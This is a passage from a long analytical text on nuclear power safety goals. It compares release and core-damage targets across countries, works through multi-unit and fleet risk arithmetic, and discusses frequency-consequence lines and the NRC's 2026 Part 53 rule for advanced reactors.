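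Japan is still debating what to do with the goal. In September 2025, *Summary of Questionnaire Responses* (Narukawa, 2025) collected the views of an expert committee on safety goals. The committee's members broadly favoured a qualitative goal that the public can understand, supported by numerical targets. They had not yet agreed whether those targets should represent what regulation must achieve or what society would like.

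Zheng and colleagues propose keeping the 100 TBq limit and the health goals as a ceiling and having each owner set further targets below its plant's current calculated risk. They fear that a uniform CDF target of 10⁻⁴ would encourage complacency, because Japanese plants already report much lower values. A strict target of 10⁻⁶ could tempt owners to adjust their models until they pass. However, owners that set their own targets have a similar temptation to start with a pessimistic estimate, which makes the next reduction easy. Zheng and colleagues would therefore require physical improvements to the plant, reviewed every ten years, and close examination of the models by the regulator. Japan's regulator would first have to build up its ability to examine them.

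### Canada and the wider comparison

Canada's goals for new plants limit releases of two isotopes. A release of more than 1,000 TBq of iodine-131, which could force a temporary evacuation, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. A release of more than 100 TBq of caesium-137, which could force people to move away for a long time, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The iodine goal covers accidents that could force a temporary evacuation even if they stay within a caesium limit.

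Hellström compared criteria in more than a dozen countries, and most of the figures below come from that work. All are frequencies per reactor-year, for existing plants first and then for new ones:

| Country | Core damage | Large release | Status and hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 5 × 10⁻⁷ (over 100 TBq) | Limits for new plants, aims for older ones; all hazards |
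| Japan | 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁶ (over 100 TBq) | Provisional aims; terrorism excluded from the release goal |
| Canada | New plants: 10⁻⁵ | New plants: 10⁻⁶ (over 100 TBq) | Design goals |
| Sweden | Owners choose | Owners choose; no single event over 100 TBq | Legal limit on the amount, existing plants only; separate frequency bands for external hazards |
| United States | 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁴ | Early releases: 10⁻⁵ / all large releases: 10⁻⁶ | Aims; sabotage excluded |
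| France | 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁵ | None | Guidance values |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁶ | None | Limits |
| Slovenia | 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁶ | Upper values, with objectives ten times lower |
| India | 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁷ | Internal events alone must keep core damage below 10⁻⁶ |

Slovakia and the Czech Republic follow the pattern of the international INSAG targets, with 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for large releases at existing plants, and a tenth of each at new ones. Most of the countries require the total to include every type of event and operating state, though some judge earthquakes separately.

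A lower number in the table does not necessarily mean a stricter criterion. India's release criterion is a fifth of Finland's, but the two are comparable only if both countries define a large release the same way. Even the definition of core damage varies, because analysts in different countries assume that it begins at different fuel temperatures.

### What the limit captures and what it misses

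The criterion is far stricter than the American health objectives when an accident ruins land without killing anyone. In the earlier example, a plant could have a Fukushima-like accident every 1,450 years and still meet the cancer objective. Japan's goal would allow one every million years, making it about 700 times stricter.

The size of a release only loosely determines the damage. If 100 TBq settled evenly over 100 square kilometres, each square metre would receive a million becquerels, almost twice the level at which the Soviet authorities placed land under strict control after Chernobyl. Over 10,000 square kilometres, the contamination would be about a fiftieth of that level. Rain while the plume is overhead can cause the heavier contamination, and a steady wind out to sea can make the release almost harmless on land. The limit is also the same for a plant beside a city as for one on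 an empty coast, so it gives companies no reason to build in remote places.

A caesium-137 limit gives little information about releases of other isotopes. Xenon and krypton gases pass through a water filter that traps most of the caesium, and can expose people nearby as the cloud passes. The Fukushima reactors released about as much caesium-134 as caesium-137, and the caesium-134, with its half-life of two years, gave much of the early dose from the ground. The Finnish decision of 1991 partly covers this gap by requiring that, from three months after an accident, fallout from elements other than caesium be no more hazardous than 100 TBq of caesium-137.

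Because the limit is a fixed amount, it also allows a large reactor to release a smaller share of its caesium than a small one. If caesium inventory is proportional to heat output, based on Barsebäck's figures, 100 TBq is only 0.04 percent of the inventory at Olkiluoto 3, which produces about 4,300 megawatts of heat, but 10 percent of the inventory of a reactor producing 18 megawatts. A fixed amount makes sense if the aim is to protect land, because contamination depends on the amount released, not the percentage. It is less reassuring if small reactors are built closer to towns, a possibility Hellström raises. In 2023 Canada combined its design rules for large and small reactors in one document, CNSC's *REGDOC-2.5.2, Design of Reactor Facilities*.

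The threshold also produces odd results. Suppose one plant releases 110 TBq twice in a million reactor-years, and another releases 10,000 TBq once in two million. The first fails the Japanese goal and the second passes, although its average yearly release is 23 times higher. A plant that releases 99 TBq once in 1,000 years would also pass. A ladder like Sweden's would fail that last plant but, like the other criteria, treats a release just above 100 TBq the same as one the size of Chernobyl's. A regulator could add a much lower frequency limit for releases above, say, 10,000 TBq, but would then have to rely on frequency estimates for accidents even rarer than those analysts already struggle to calculate.

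A goal set for each reactor can fail to limit the total release from an accident that affects several reactors. If an earthquake caused three neighbouring reactors to release 60 TBq each, none would exceed the limit, but the surrounding land would be exposed to a total release of 180 TBq.

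## Risk per reactor, per site and for the whole fleet

Most safety goals apply to one reactor at a time, but reactors often stand in groups, and about 400 operate worldwide. If each of them just met the common target of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, a core would melt somewhere every 25 years on average. The same calculation for other targets and fleet sizes gives these average intervals between core melts:

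| Target per reactor-year | 100 reactors | 400 reactors | 1,200 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 years | 25 years | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 years | 250 years | 83 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 years | 2,500 years | 830 years |

If each of 400 reactors has a core melt frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, the fleet has a 37 percent chance of no core melt in a given 25 years and a 26 percent chance of two or more. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, use a fleet of this size to show how widely estimates of major accident frequency differ. Past events suggest a frequency of about 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year, or an average of one accident every 25 years across the fleet, while PRAs suggest 10⁻⁶, or one every 2,500 years.

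### Many modules on one site

A neighbour's risk also grows with the number of reactors on the site. Suppose a company builds 12 small reactors, or modules, on one site, and the regulator applies the American limit of 10⁻⁵ a year for the large early release frequency (LERF) to each module. Together the modules could have 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ such releases a year. The neighbours' risk would stay within the 1986 objective for prompt death, 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, only if each release gave them less than a 0.4 percent chance of dying. If that chance were 3 percent, the figure the NRC took from its Surry analysis, their risk would be about seven times the objective.

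A small module contains less radioactive material, so its releases may well be mild enough. But if the regulator applied the health objective itself to each module, the small size would not help, because each of the 12 modules could pose the full risk the objective allows. This matters for Part 53, the NRC's 2026 rule for advanced reactors, because companies plan to build some of these designs in groups.

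### Why the risks do not simply add up

Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, give the formula for a site with two reactors:

Site core damage frequency = CDF of reactor 1 + CDF of reactor 2 − frequency of accidents that damage both

Without the last term, the sum would count every accident that damages both cores twice. If two reactors each have a CDF of 10⁻⁴ per year and their accidents are independent, both cores will be damaged in the same year only once in 100 million years on average, and the site's frequency is almost exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year. If every accident affects both reactors, the site's frequency is only 10⁻⁴ per year, but each accident damages two cores.

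Adding the risks of individual reactors gives the correct expected number of damaged cores whether accidents happen separately or together. The sum does not show whether they happen together, which can make the consequences much worse. For example, in a PRA with the usual 150-rem threshold for early death, two accidents years apart that each give a neighbour 100 rem would cause no early death, but the same two releases on one day could.

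At Fukushima Daiichi, one tsunami led to three core melts. If each of those reactors had a CDF of 10⁻⁴ and they failed independently, the chance of all three melting in the same year would be one in a trillion. Hydrogen from Unit 3 also flowed through shared ducts into the Unit 4 building and exploded there, although Unit 4 had no fuel in its core.

### How analysts build a multi-unit PRA

A multi-unit PRA starts from the PRA of a single reactor and adds the connections between reactors. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes the NRC's method. Analysts first identify the initiating events that would shut down both reactors, immediately or eventually, such as earthquakes or the loss of grid power. They then list what the reactors share, including switchyards, water supplies, portable pumps and connected buildings. Finally, they look for less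 visible connections. Identical pumps may have the same defect, operators follow the same procedures, and an earthquake may break the same equipment in both units.

NRC staff gave each connection a coupling factor, the chance that a failure at one reactor also happens at the other. There is too little data on such double failures to measure this chance, so they used generic values that they considered pessimistic. They used 0.2 for most common-cause failures and 1, meaning that the failure always happens at both reactors, for some large groups of components, failure to restore grid power and much earthquake damage.

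Suppose the invented plant from the first section has an identical twin next door, and half of all grid failures affect both. The accident sequence in which the grid, the diesel generators and the steam-driven pump all fail contributes 2 × 10⁻⁵ to each plant's CDF. With a coupling factor of 0.2 for the generators, the NRC's simplified method gives a frequency for double accidents of:

2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

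If the twins failed independently after losing the grid, the result would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹, or 500 times lower. However, the simplified method leaves out the second plant's steam-driven pump, which would also have to fail. Including the pump's failure probability of 0.04 reduces the frequency to 8 × 10⁻⁸. Cooper and Kuritzky acknowledge that the method can overestimate in this way and allow analysts to refine the result where it matters.

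### The NRC's study of a two-reactor site

The NRC's commissioners ordered the Level 3 PRA project in September 2011, six months after the Fukushima accident. The agency had not completed a Level 3 PRA since its 1990 study of five plants. The volunteer site is Vogtle Units 1 and 2, in Georgia, according to an NRC presentation. The project covers both reactors, their two connected spent fuel pools and the dry casks that hold older fuel. It models the site as it was in 2012, so the main results leave out the portable pumps and generators that American plant owners added after Fukushima.

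Each reactor had a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per year of operation at power, slightly above the American benchmark. Accidents that damage both cores had a frequency of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, about a tenth as high. This is about 800 times what it would be if the two reactors were independent, but adding the two reactors' frequencies would still overstate the site's total by only about 5 percent.

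| Cause | Share of double accidents |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 53% |
| Loss of service water, which cools equipment | 25% |
| Loss of grid power | 14% |
| High winds | 6% |
| Fires | 2% |

Accidents at both reactors made up 90 to 100 percent of the core damage frequency from the strongest earthquakes, but less than 5 percent of the frequency from losses of grid power. The overall figure of a tenth may be too low for sites with a greater earthquake hazard, or for sites with more shared systems, since these two reactors share little equipment.

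In a companion paper, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) examine an earthquake strong enough to damage both reactors and crack the fuel pools. Operators would have about 10 hours to refill the pools and about 22 hours to start spraying water inside the containments, using the same portable pumps, water tanks and staff for both jobs. In some of the combinations they studied, the pools would expose the population to more than twice the dose from both reactors together. The estimated frequency of such an earthquake causing releases from both reactors and all the pools was very low, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

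The cancer risk to a resident within 10 miles from accidents at one reactor running at power was 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ a year, about 3 percent of the 1986 objective. Doubling this for two reactors would bring it to only about 6 percent. So at this site the choice between a goal per reactor and a goal per site hardly matters for the health objective, but it does matter for core damage.

The researchers did not calculate the total risk of the site because they lacked some inputs, such as accidents involving one reactor and the pools, and expected the total to offer no new insights. Leaving it out is reasonable if the purpose is to find weaknesses, but a regulator would need the total to check a whole-site goal. The 2025 report also warns that the analysis quickly becomes complicated with more than two reactors. If each reactor can have 10 kinds of release, two reactors have 100 combinations and six have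 a million.

### Whole-site goals in Canada and at the IAEA

In 2017, 138 of the world's 192 nuclear power sites had more than one reactor. Canada had reason to study the risk from whole sites because the large stations in Ontario have four or more reactors that share containment systems. When the Canadian regulator renewed the Pickering station's licence in 2013, it asked the owner for a probabilistic risk assessment of the whole site or a method for producing one.

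The IAEA published a roadmap for multi-unit PRA in 2019 and proposed a set of risk measures for whole sites. Its *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) gives a detailed method and practical examples. To turn a measure into a goal, someone must still decide what value is acceptable. Britain has done this for deaths, with whole-site targets for individual risk and for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

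Applying an existing reactor target unchanged to a whole site would have odd effects. If a site with one reactor at 10⁻⁴ had to stay below 10⁻⁴ in total, its owner could not add even a very safe second reactor without improving the first. The owner might build the new reactor elsewhere, exposing new neighbours to risk.

### Counting the core melts

The historical record can be used to check PRAs, but the result depends on what counts as an accident. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) count five accidents at commercial plants in 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) use a longer list of partial and full core melts going back to 1959, and count Fukushima as one event.

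| Accidents counted | Fukushima as one | Fukushima as three |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 in 15,000 reactor-years (2.0 × 10⁻⁴) | 5 in 15,000 (3.3 × 10⁻⁴) |
| Longer list | 10 in 14,500 (6.9 × 10⁻⁴) | 12 in 14,500 (8.3 × 10⁻⁴) |

All four rates exceed 10⁻⁴, but the evidence against that figure is weaker than it looks. At 10⁻⁴, we would expect 1.5 melts in 15,000 reactor-years. The chance of five or more independent melts would be about 2 percent, but the chance of three or more would be 19 percent. The shorter list therefore seems to rule out 10⁻⁴ only if Fukushima's three melts are treated as independent accidents, which they were not. A historical average of 10⁻⁵ is much harder to defend, since even three accidents would have had a chance of only about 1 in 2,000.

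Counting Fukushima as three core melts is still right for comparing the average number of melted cores with a target per reactor, but counting it as one accident is better for estimating how often an accident happens somewhere in the fleet. According to SciTechDaily, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry concluded that core melts may occur once every 10 to 20 years worldwide, 200 times more often than earlier estimates. An excerpt republished by WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, shows that they counted four catastrophic melts, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Counting sites instead of reactors would reduce the four to two and halve their rate.

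Another mistake is to treat an expected number of accidents as a probability. In 2011 two French writers multiplied a rate of four reactor accidents in 14,000 reactor-years by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years. They got 1.22 and called an accident in Europe a statistical certainty. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque object that no probability can exceed 1. But even the correct formula, 1 − exp(−1.22), gives a probability of about 70 percent, so the conclusion depends much more on whether the old accident rate still applies than on the formula.

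### Do old reactors predict new ones?

Defenders of nuclear power reply that it does not, because designs and operation have improved. The longer list supports them, since only three of its ten events involved commercial pressurised- or boiling-water reactors, the types that make up most of today's fleet. The others include two experimental American reactors and several early gas-cooled ones.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tested how much this matters by fitting four models to the same accidents, before and after adding Fukushima:

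| Model | Rate estimated for 2010 | Rate estimated for 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Constant rate, combined with an earlier PRA result | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Steady improvement over time | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Recent years weighted more heavily | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |

They prefer the last model because reactors run for decades and safety changes spread slowly through the fleet. In that model, Fukushima raised the estimated rate 44-fold, although they mention only a factor of ten in their abstract. For 400 reactors, the 2011 estimates range from one melt every 78 years to one every 15 months, and with so few events they depend largely on the choice of model. The higher rate did not persist, though the estimate from their preferred model would also have fallen after each year without an accident.

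Core melts are rare, so Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied 174 events of all sizes, including some at mines and fuel factories, and ranked them by cost. They found that the rate of events costing at least $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl, and then levelled off at 2 to 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. In their model, an event ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times as rare, and Fukushima alone accounts for about 60 percent of all losses.

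From the frequency and spread of costs, they calculated a 50 percent chance of another loss as large as Fukushima's within 50 years. They called the uncertainty "tremendous", and in a 2016 study they lengthened the period to 60 to 150 years. They accepted that the industry learns from accidents, but argued that insurers find stable patterns among clients who also learn. This argument is stronger for moderate losses, which happen often enough to check for such patterns, than for the largest ones.

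Two of the same researchers, Wheatley and Sornette, reached a more favourable result in 2018 with Kröger and Nusbaumer, who worked at a Swiss nuclear plant. They added up the estimated chances of core damage in near misses, which are far more numerous than melts. On this measure, the American CDF fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below 10⁻⁴ and perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵. This is the best evidence that the historical average overstates the present risk of American reactors. But it depends partly on PRA models, and Wheatley and colleagues warn that it may not fully capture rare accidents beyond the design basis. Their estimate for Eastern Europe was roughly 5 × 10⁻⁴ even without Chernobyl, although they think safety there has probably improved since.

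Estimates based on near misses may be too low for accidents like Fukushima. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, attribute 95 percent of the risk to external factors. They calculate that new designs focused on these factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years across the world's fleet.

### Which total should a goal limit?

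The main argument for a goal per reactor is that it is practical, because each owner controls its own reactor and an inspector can examine one PRA without waiting for a model of the neighbouring units. But such a goal gives a company that builds 12 small reactors 12 times the risk allowance of a company that builds one large reactor with the same total output.

A site goal removes this advantage and comes closest to what neighbours care about, since they face the combined risk. It also makes owners examine shared equipment and staffing. However, the combined risk is difficult to calculate, and the allowance must be divided among the reactors, which is a particular problem if different companies own them.

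In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed measuring risk per unit of electricity, which treats large and small reactors alike and allows comparison with other energy sources. Wheatley and colleagues assume one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, an average cost of $100 billion per accident and 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year from each reactor. The expected cost is then 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which they estimate is several times lower than the accident and pollution costs of fossil fuels. But this average gives no special weight to a single very large loss, and it does not protect people living near a site that produces a lot of electricity.

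Only a fleet goal directly limits how often an accident happens somewhere in the fleet. In 1986, Commissioner Bernthal wanted a goal of severe core damage no more than once in 100 years across the United States. Applied to 400 reactors worldwide, his limit would require an average CDF of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and with 1,200 reactors it would be 8 × 10⁻⁶. Each new reactor would therefore tighten the limit for all the others. No regulator has authority over the world's fleet, and even a national regulator would have to decide whether old or new plants should make the improvements.

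A regulator could combine the three levels by limiting the fleet's total risk and each site's risk, then deriving reactor targets that satisfy both limits. Owners would still have a target for each reactor, but the regulator would have to revise the targets as the fleet grew.

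## Frequency-consequence targets and the Part 53 rule for advanced reactors

Core damage frequency (CDF) is of little use for judging some reactors that American companies now plan to build, such as certain molten-salt reactors and gas-cooled reactors with coated fuel particles, because they cannot melt down in the usual sense. But analysts can still estimate how often an accident would release radioactive material and what dose someone living nearby would receive. A frequency-consequence target is a line on a chart of those two quantities, and analysts compare each accident sequence with that line.

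F. R. Farmer drew a frequency-consequence line in 1967 for releases of iodine-131. The NRC now accepts a line that American utilities developed for reactors not cooled by water. Its new licensing rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, draws heavily on the utilities' method but includes neither their line nor the 1986 health objectives. Applicants propose their own measures of risk instead.

### The industry's chart

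The line comes from the Licensing Modernization Project, which utilities led and the Department of Energy helped fund, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1439*. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, published the method in 2019 as NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed it in 2020 in Regulatory Guide 1.233.

Analysts start with a PRA and group accident sequences that have a similar cause, plant response and release into families. For each family they calculate a mean frequency and the dose a person at the site boundary would receive in 30 days, and they plot both with their uncertainties. Grouping matters because an analyst could otherwise split one family into ten and make each look ten times rarer without making the plant any safer.

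The frequencies are per plant-year, and a plant can include several reactors. A company that builds 12 small reactors on one site therefore cannot claim a separate allowance for each. The line passes through these points:

| Frequency per plant-year | Dose at the site boundary | Origin of the dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 rem | Yearly limit for a member of the public |
| 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² | 1 rem | Federal guides on when to evacuate or shelter |
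| 10⁻⁴ | 25 rem | Siting rules for design-basis accidents |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 750 rem | The 1986 objective for prompt death |

A dose of 750 rem is almost always fatal. If a person at the boundary would receive that dose 5 times in 10 million years, their yearly risk of prompt death is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is the limit in the 1986 policy. Between 25 and 750 rem, the frequency-consequence target requires a dose ten times larger to be about 36 times rarer. The British dose bands require it to be only ten times rarer.

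A plant could keep every event family below the line and still pose too much risk in total. Even one family with a dose of 1 rem and a frequency of 10⁻² a year would give someone at the boundary a yearly cancer risk of 5.8 × 10⁻⁶, almost three times the 1986 objective. The average risk to residents within 10 miles would be much lower. NEI 18-04 therefore has analysts add up the risk from all the families and compare the totals with both quantitative health objectives (QHOs).

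### A helium leak, worked through

Suppose a gas-cooled plant has a large leak of its helium coolant once in 100 years. Electric blowers should keep the remaining gas moving through the core, but they fail 1 time in 10. If they fail, water-filled panels around the reactor vessel can carry the heat away without pumps, but the panels fail 1 time in 1,000.

| Outcome when the blowers fail | Frequency per plant-year | Dose at the boundary | Dose on the line at that frequency |
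|---|---|---|---|
| Panels work | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.999 ≈ 10⁻³ | 0.5 rem | 5 rem |
| Panels fail | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶ | 60 rem | 480 rem |

Both outcomes are well below the line. To compare them with the cancer objective, suppose the average resident within 10 miles receives a twelfth of the dose at the boundary. At the NRC's figure of 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per rem, the outcome in which the panels work adds 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ a year to that person's risk of fatal cancer, and the outcome in which they fail adds 3 × 10⁻⁹. Together these are just over 1 percent of the objective. The milder outcome accounts for most of the cancer risk because it happens 1,000 times as often. Neither outcome exposes anyone to enough radiation to cause an early death.

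### Which equipment counts as safety-related

Safety-related equipment must meet the NRC's strictest requirements for quality and testing, which makes it expensive. Under NEI 18-04, designers use the frequency-consequence chart to work out which functions need such equipment by asking what would happen without a given system.

Without the panels, the plant in the example would expose a neighbour to 60 rem once in 1,000 years, 12 times the dose on the line at that frequency. Some reliable system must therefore remove the heat, and the designer would probably classify the panels as safety-related. Without the blowers, the 60 rem dose would occur once in 100,000 years, and the dose on the line at that frequency is about 110 rem. The blowers can therefore be ordinary industrial equipment, perhaps with extra testing if they contribute enough to the total risk or to defence in depth.

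The designer then analyses the leak again as a design-basis accident, using pessimistic assumptions and assuming that only safety-related equipment works. The dose has to stay below 25 rem. This deterministic check catches some errors in the PRA, but the designer has already used the PRA to help choose which accidents and equipment to consider.

Part 53 keeps this division of equipment and calls the middle class "non-safety-related but safety-significant". *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, explains that PRA plays a largely complementary role under the NRC's older licensing rules but is central to safety classification under Part 53.

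### Why the line is not a limit

The NRC's guide treats the frequency-consequence target line as a reference for judging how much margin a plant has. An event family slightly above the line does not automatically rule out a design, and an applicant whose plant stays below it must still show adequate defence in depth. This is sensible when the estimated frequency of a rare accident may be wrong by a factor of ten.

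The agency makes a similar argument about the 25 rem criterion for design-basis accidents, also in Part 53. One commenter wanted 10 rem, partly because international bodies recommend reference levels of 2 to 10 rem for the public in an emergency. The NRC (2026) replied that 25 rem is a "design tool" and does not mean that such a dose would be acceptable. But a designer has little reason to go far below a number that reviewers use to judge the design. British designers treated the basic safety objective in much the same way.

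### The dispute over writing the health objectives into law

In January 2019, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act required the NRC to write an optional licensing framework for any reactor technology by the end of 2027. The existing rules, Parts 50 and 52, assume large water-cooled reactors, so other designs need many exemptions.

Early staff drafts included the QHOs in the text of the rule, which would have made them legal requirements. The Commission had kept them out of its regulations since 1986. The main argument for including them was that every applicant would have to meet the same published number. One member of the public also argued that leaving them out would put efficiency above health.

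Opponents replied that nobody can measure a plant's risk of causing death, so the plant's legal compliance would depend on a calculation. Two commenters thought estimated frequencies did not belong alongside criteria that inspectors can check by observation. The Commission had raised this doubt in 1983.

In March 2024 the Commission told the staff to remove the quantitative health objectives (QHOs) from the draft rule. The proposed rule of October 2024 instead required "comprehensive risk metrics", which measure a plant's overall risk, and a "risk performance objective" for each metric, the value the plant had to meet. The explanation published with the proposal still named the QHOs as one acceptable choice. White notes that risk metrics had previously been one factor in the NRC's decisions, but the proposal made them a requirement.

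The NRC received 152 submissions on the proposed rule. NEI and the United States Nuclear Industry Council wanted the metrics in guidance instead of the rule, so that each type of reactor could use a suitable one. NEI suggested that some water-cooled plants might keep CDF and large early release frequency (LERF), while microreactors might simply show that the worst credible accident would cause only a small dose.

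The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, wanted to keep the requirement but rename it a "comprehensive safety metric" and allow qualitative evaluations. It also asked the NRC to replace the compulsory PRA of all hazards with a more flexible "risk evaluation" (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025).

The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the requirement was too subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor company, wanted it deleted, calling it a "back-door" attempt to restore the health objectives. Another commenter warned that the NRC might hold similar applicants to different standards, and thought it unrealistic to develop a new metric within a single application because existing metrics had taken years of research and negotiation.

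### What the final rule requires

The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) appeared on 30 March 2026 and took effect on 29 April, 20 months before the deadline. Parts 50 and 52 remain available.

Section 53.220, titled *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* in the eCFR, contains the main passage on risk. An applicant's analysis must include "comprehensive risk metrics that satisfy associated risk performance objectives". These must be acceptable to the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety", but the section gives no numbers.

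In its response to comments, the NRC states that "10 CFR Part 53 does not require the use of the QHOs". It calls them "one acceptable approach" and lets applicants propose others. It declined to move the requirement into guidance, because that would remove a "foundational element" of the framework. It did not change section 53.220 in response to these comments, so the final rule follows the proposal on this point.

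The larger change is in how applicants analyse risk. The proposed rule required a PRA, but the final text, in eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, allows a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination. The owner must update the analysis at least every five years. Applicants define the criteria for judging each accident or group of accidents. They can use the frequency-consequence line from NEI 18-04 but do not have to.

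The NRC also dropped the single failure criterion, under which designers of water-cooled reactors assume that any one component may fail when needed. NRC's *Part 53* explains that the criterion ignores how much a component matters to risk. Applicants still may not rely on one feature alone to handle the whole range of accidents. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours reform of nuclear regulation, considers even this requirement too rigid. It argues in its own *Part 53* that for reactors with strong inherent safety, extra layers of protection may add complexity without materially changing the risk.

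Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defended the rule as "removing the friction in legacy frameworks", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. He said the older rules dated from a time when engineers knew less about the technology and had weaker analytical tools.

### Comparing plants that use different metrics

The choice of metric can change which improvements look worthwhile. Suppose the owner of the gas-cooled plant proposes to limit the frequency of doses above 25 rem. Only the accident in which the panels fail would count, so the designer would concentrate on the panels. Under the cancer objective, the accident in which the panels work contributes eight times as much risk as the one in which they fail, so the designer would do better to prevent leaks or improve the blowers. If two companies chose different metrics, people living nearby could not tell from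 the results which plant was safer.

The NRC answers that it expects each plant to meet an appropriate standard independently, and that Part 53 is not meant to establish safety by comparing reactors. Yet in rejecting the Union of Concerned Scientists' objection, it asserts that the rule will ensure safety "comparable to the existing fleet". That claim requires a comparison, and the text of the rule does not give a common scale for making it.

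The Breakthrough Institute expects most applicants to choose established benchmarks because these are less likely to cause delays. The QHOs would then become an implicit standard. The NRC denies that naming them has this effect and promises further guidance. In August 2026 it published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, and took comments until 21 September.

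A simple remedy would be to have every applicant report the two health risks for information, whatever metric it used to obtain the licence. This would keep the results comparable without turning the objectives into limits, but every applicant would need some form of Level 3 analysis. A microreactor with very small releases could use a rough upper estimate.

Even a common health metric would not capture some differences. Part 53 lets companies propose sites in areas with more than about 25,000 residents if they weigh the risks to society against the benefits. The QHOs do not account for the larger population or for contaminated land. Neither does the chart in NEI 18-04, which uses only the dose at the site boundary.

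### Assessing a reactor that has never run

A PRA of a water-cooled reactor uses decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Designers of new reactor types can use some of these data, but not for unfamiliar components. The panels in the example were assumed to fail 1 time in 1,000. By the 3/N rule from the first section, confirming that figure with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

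The exact figure matters less when the margin is large. The plant would stay below the line unless the panels failed more than about 1 time in 40, and about 120 successful tests could rule that out. The NRC similarly writes that the margin between a plant's calculated risk and its objective can help determine how rigorous the analysis has to be.

Such tests would not reveal a cause that disables several systems at once. If an earthquake broke the helium pipe, the blowers and the panels together once in 10,000 years, the 60 rem dose would be more than twice the 25 rem on the target line at that frequency. An analyst who left out this earthquake would see a comfortable margin, much as TEPCO's analysts did when they left out tsunamis.

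Romney Duffey, commenting on the proposed rule, called its event categories arbitrary because nobody can verify low frequencies outside human experience. The NRC replied that such categories are well established, which does not address whether the frequencies are right. Its better defence is that applicants must also analyse design-basis accidents deterministically and provide defence in depth. The NRC agreed with another commenter who argued, quoting a National Academies report, that new accident scenarios will always appear.

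At Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, the last American gas-cooled power reactor, the coated fuel worked well, but problems with supporting equipment made the plant unreliable. Water repeatedly leaked into the helium from the circulator bearings, and the plant was shut down for much of its life before it closed in 1989.

Allowing other kinds of risk evaluation avoids some of these difficulties. If a company can show that even the worst physically plausible release would cause a very small dose, the frequency of that release hardly matters. The argument then depends on whether the analysts have found the worst release. Engineers can examine this through experiments and calculations. The argument is much easier to make for small reactors than for large ones.

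### Permits and rules in 2026

The NRC issued a construction permit for the Long Mott plant in Texas on 9 November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*). The plant's four gas-cooled reactors will supply a Dow chemical works with steam and electricity. The permit was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years and the third for an advanced reactor in 2026, according to the NRC (2026).

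Long Mott does not test Part 53, because the company applied under Part 50. The staff based its approval, in NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), on a preliminary design. Its review will be more demanding at the operating licence stage, when the owner must describe the finished plant. TerraPower also applied under Part 50, and used NEI 18-04 in its 2024 construction permit application for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming.

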